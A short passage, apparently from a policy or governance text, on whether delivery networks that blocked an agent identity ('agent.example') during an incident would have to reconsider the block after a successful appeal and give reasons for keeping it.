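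Even if agent.example won its appeal, a delivery network that blocked it during the incident could keep the block in place, because the issuer has no authority over the network. Any network that used the shared list would therefore have to promise to reconsider its own blocks when an appeal succeeded, and to give its reasons if it kept them.
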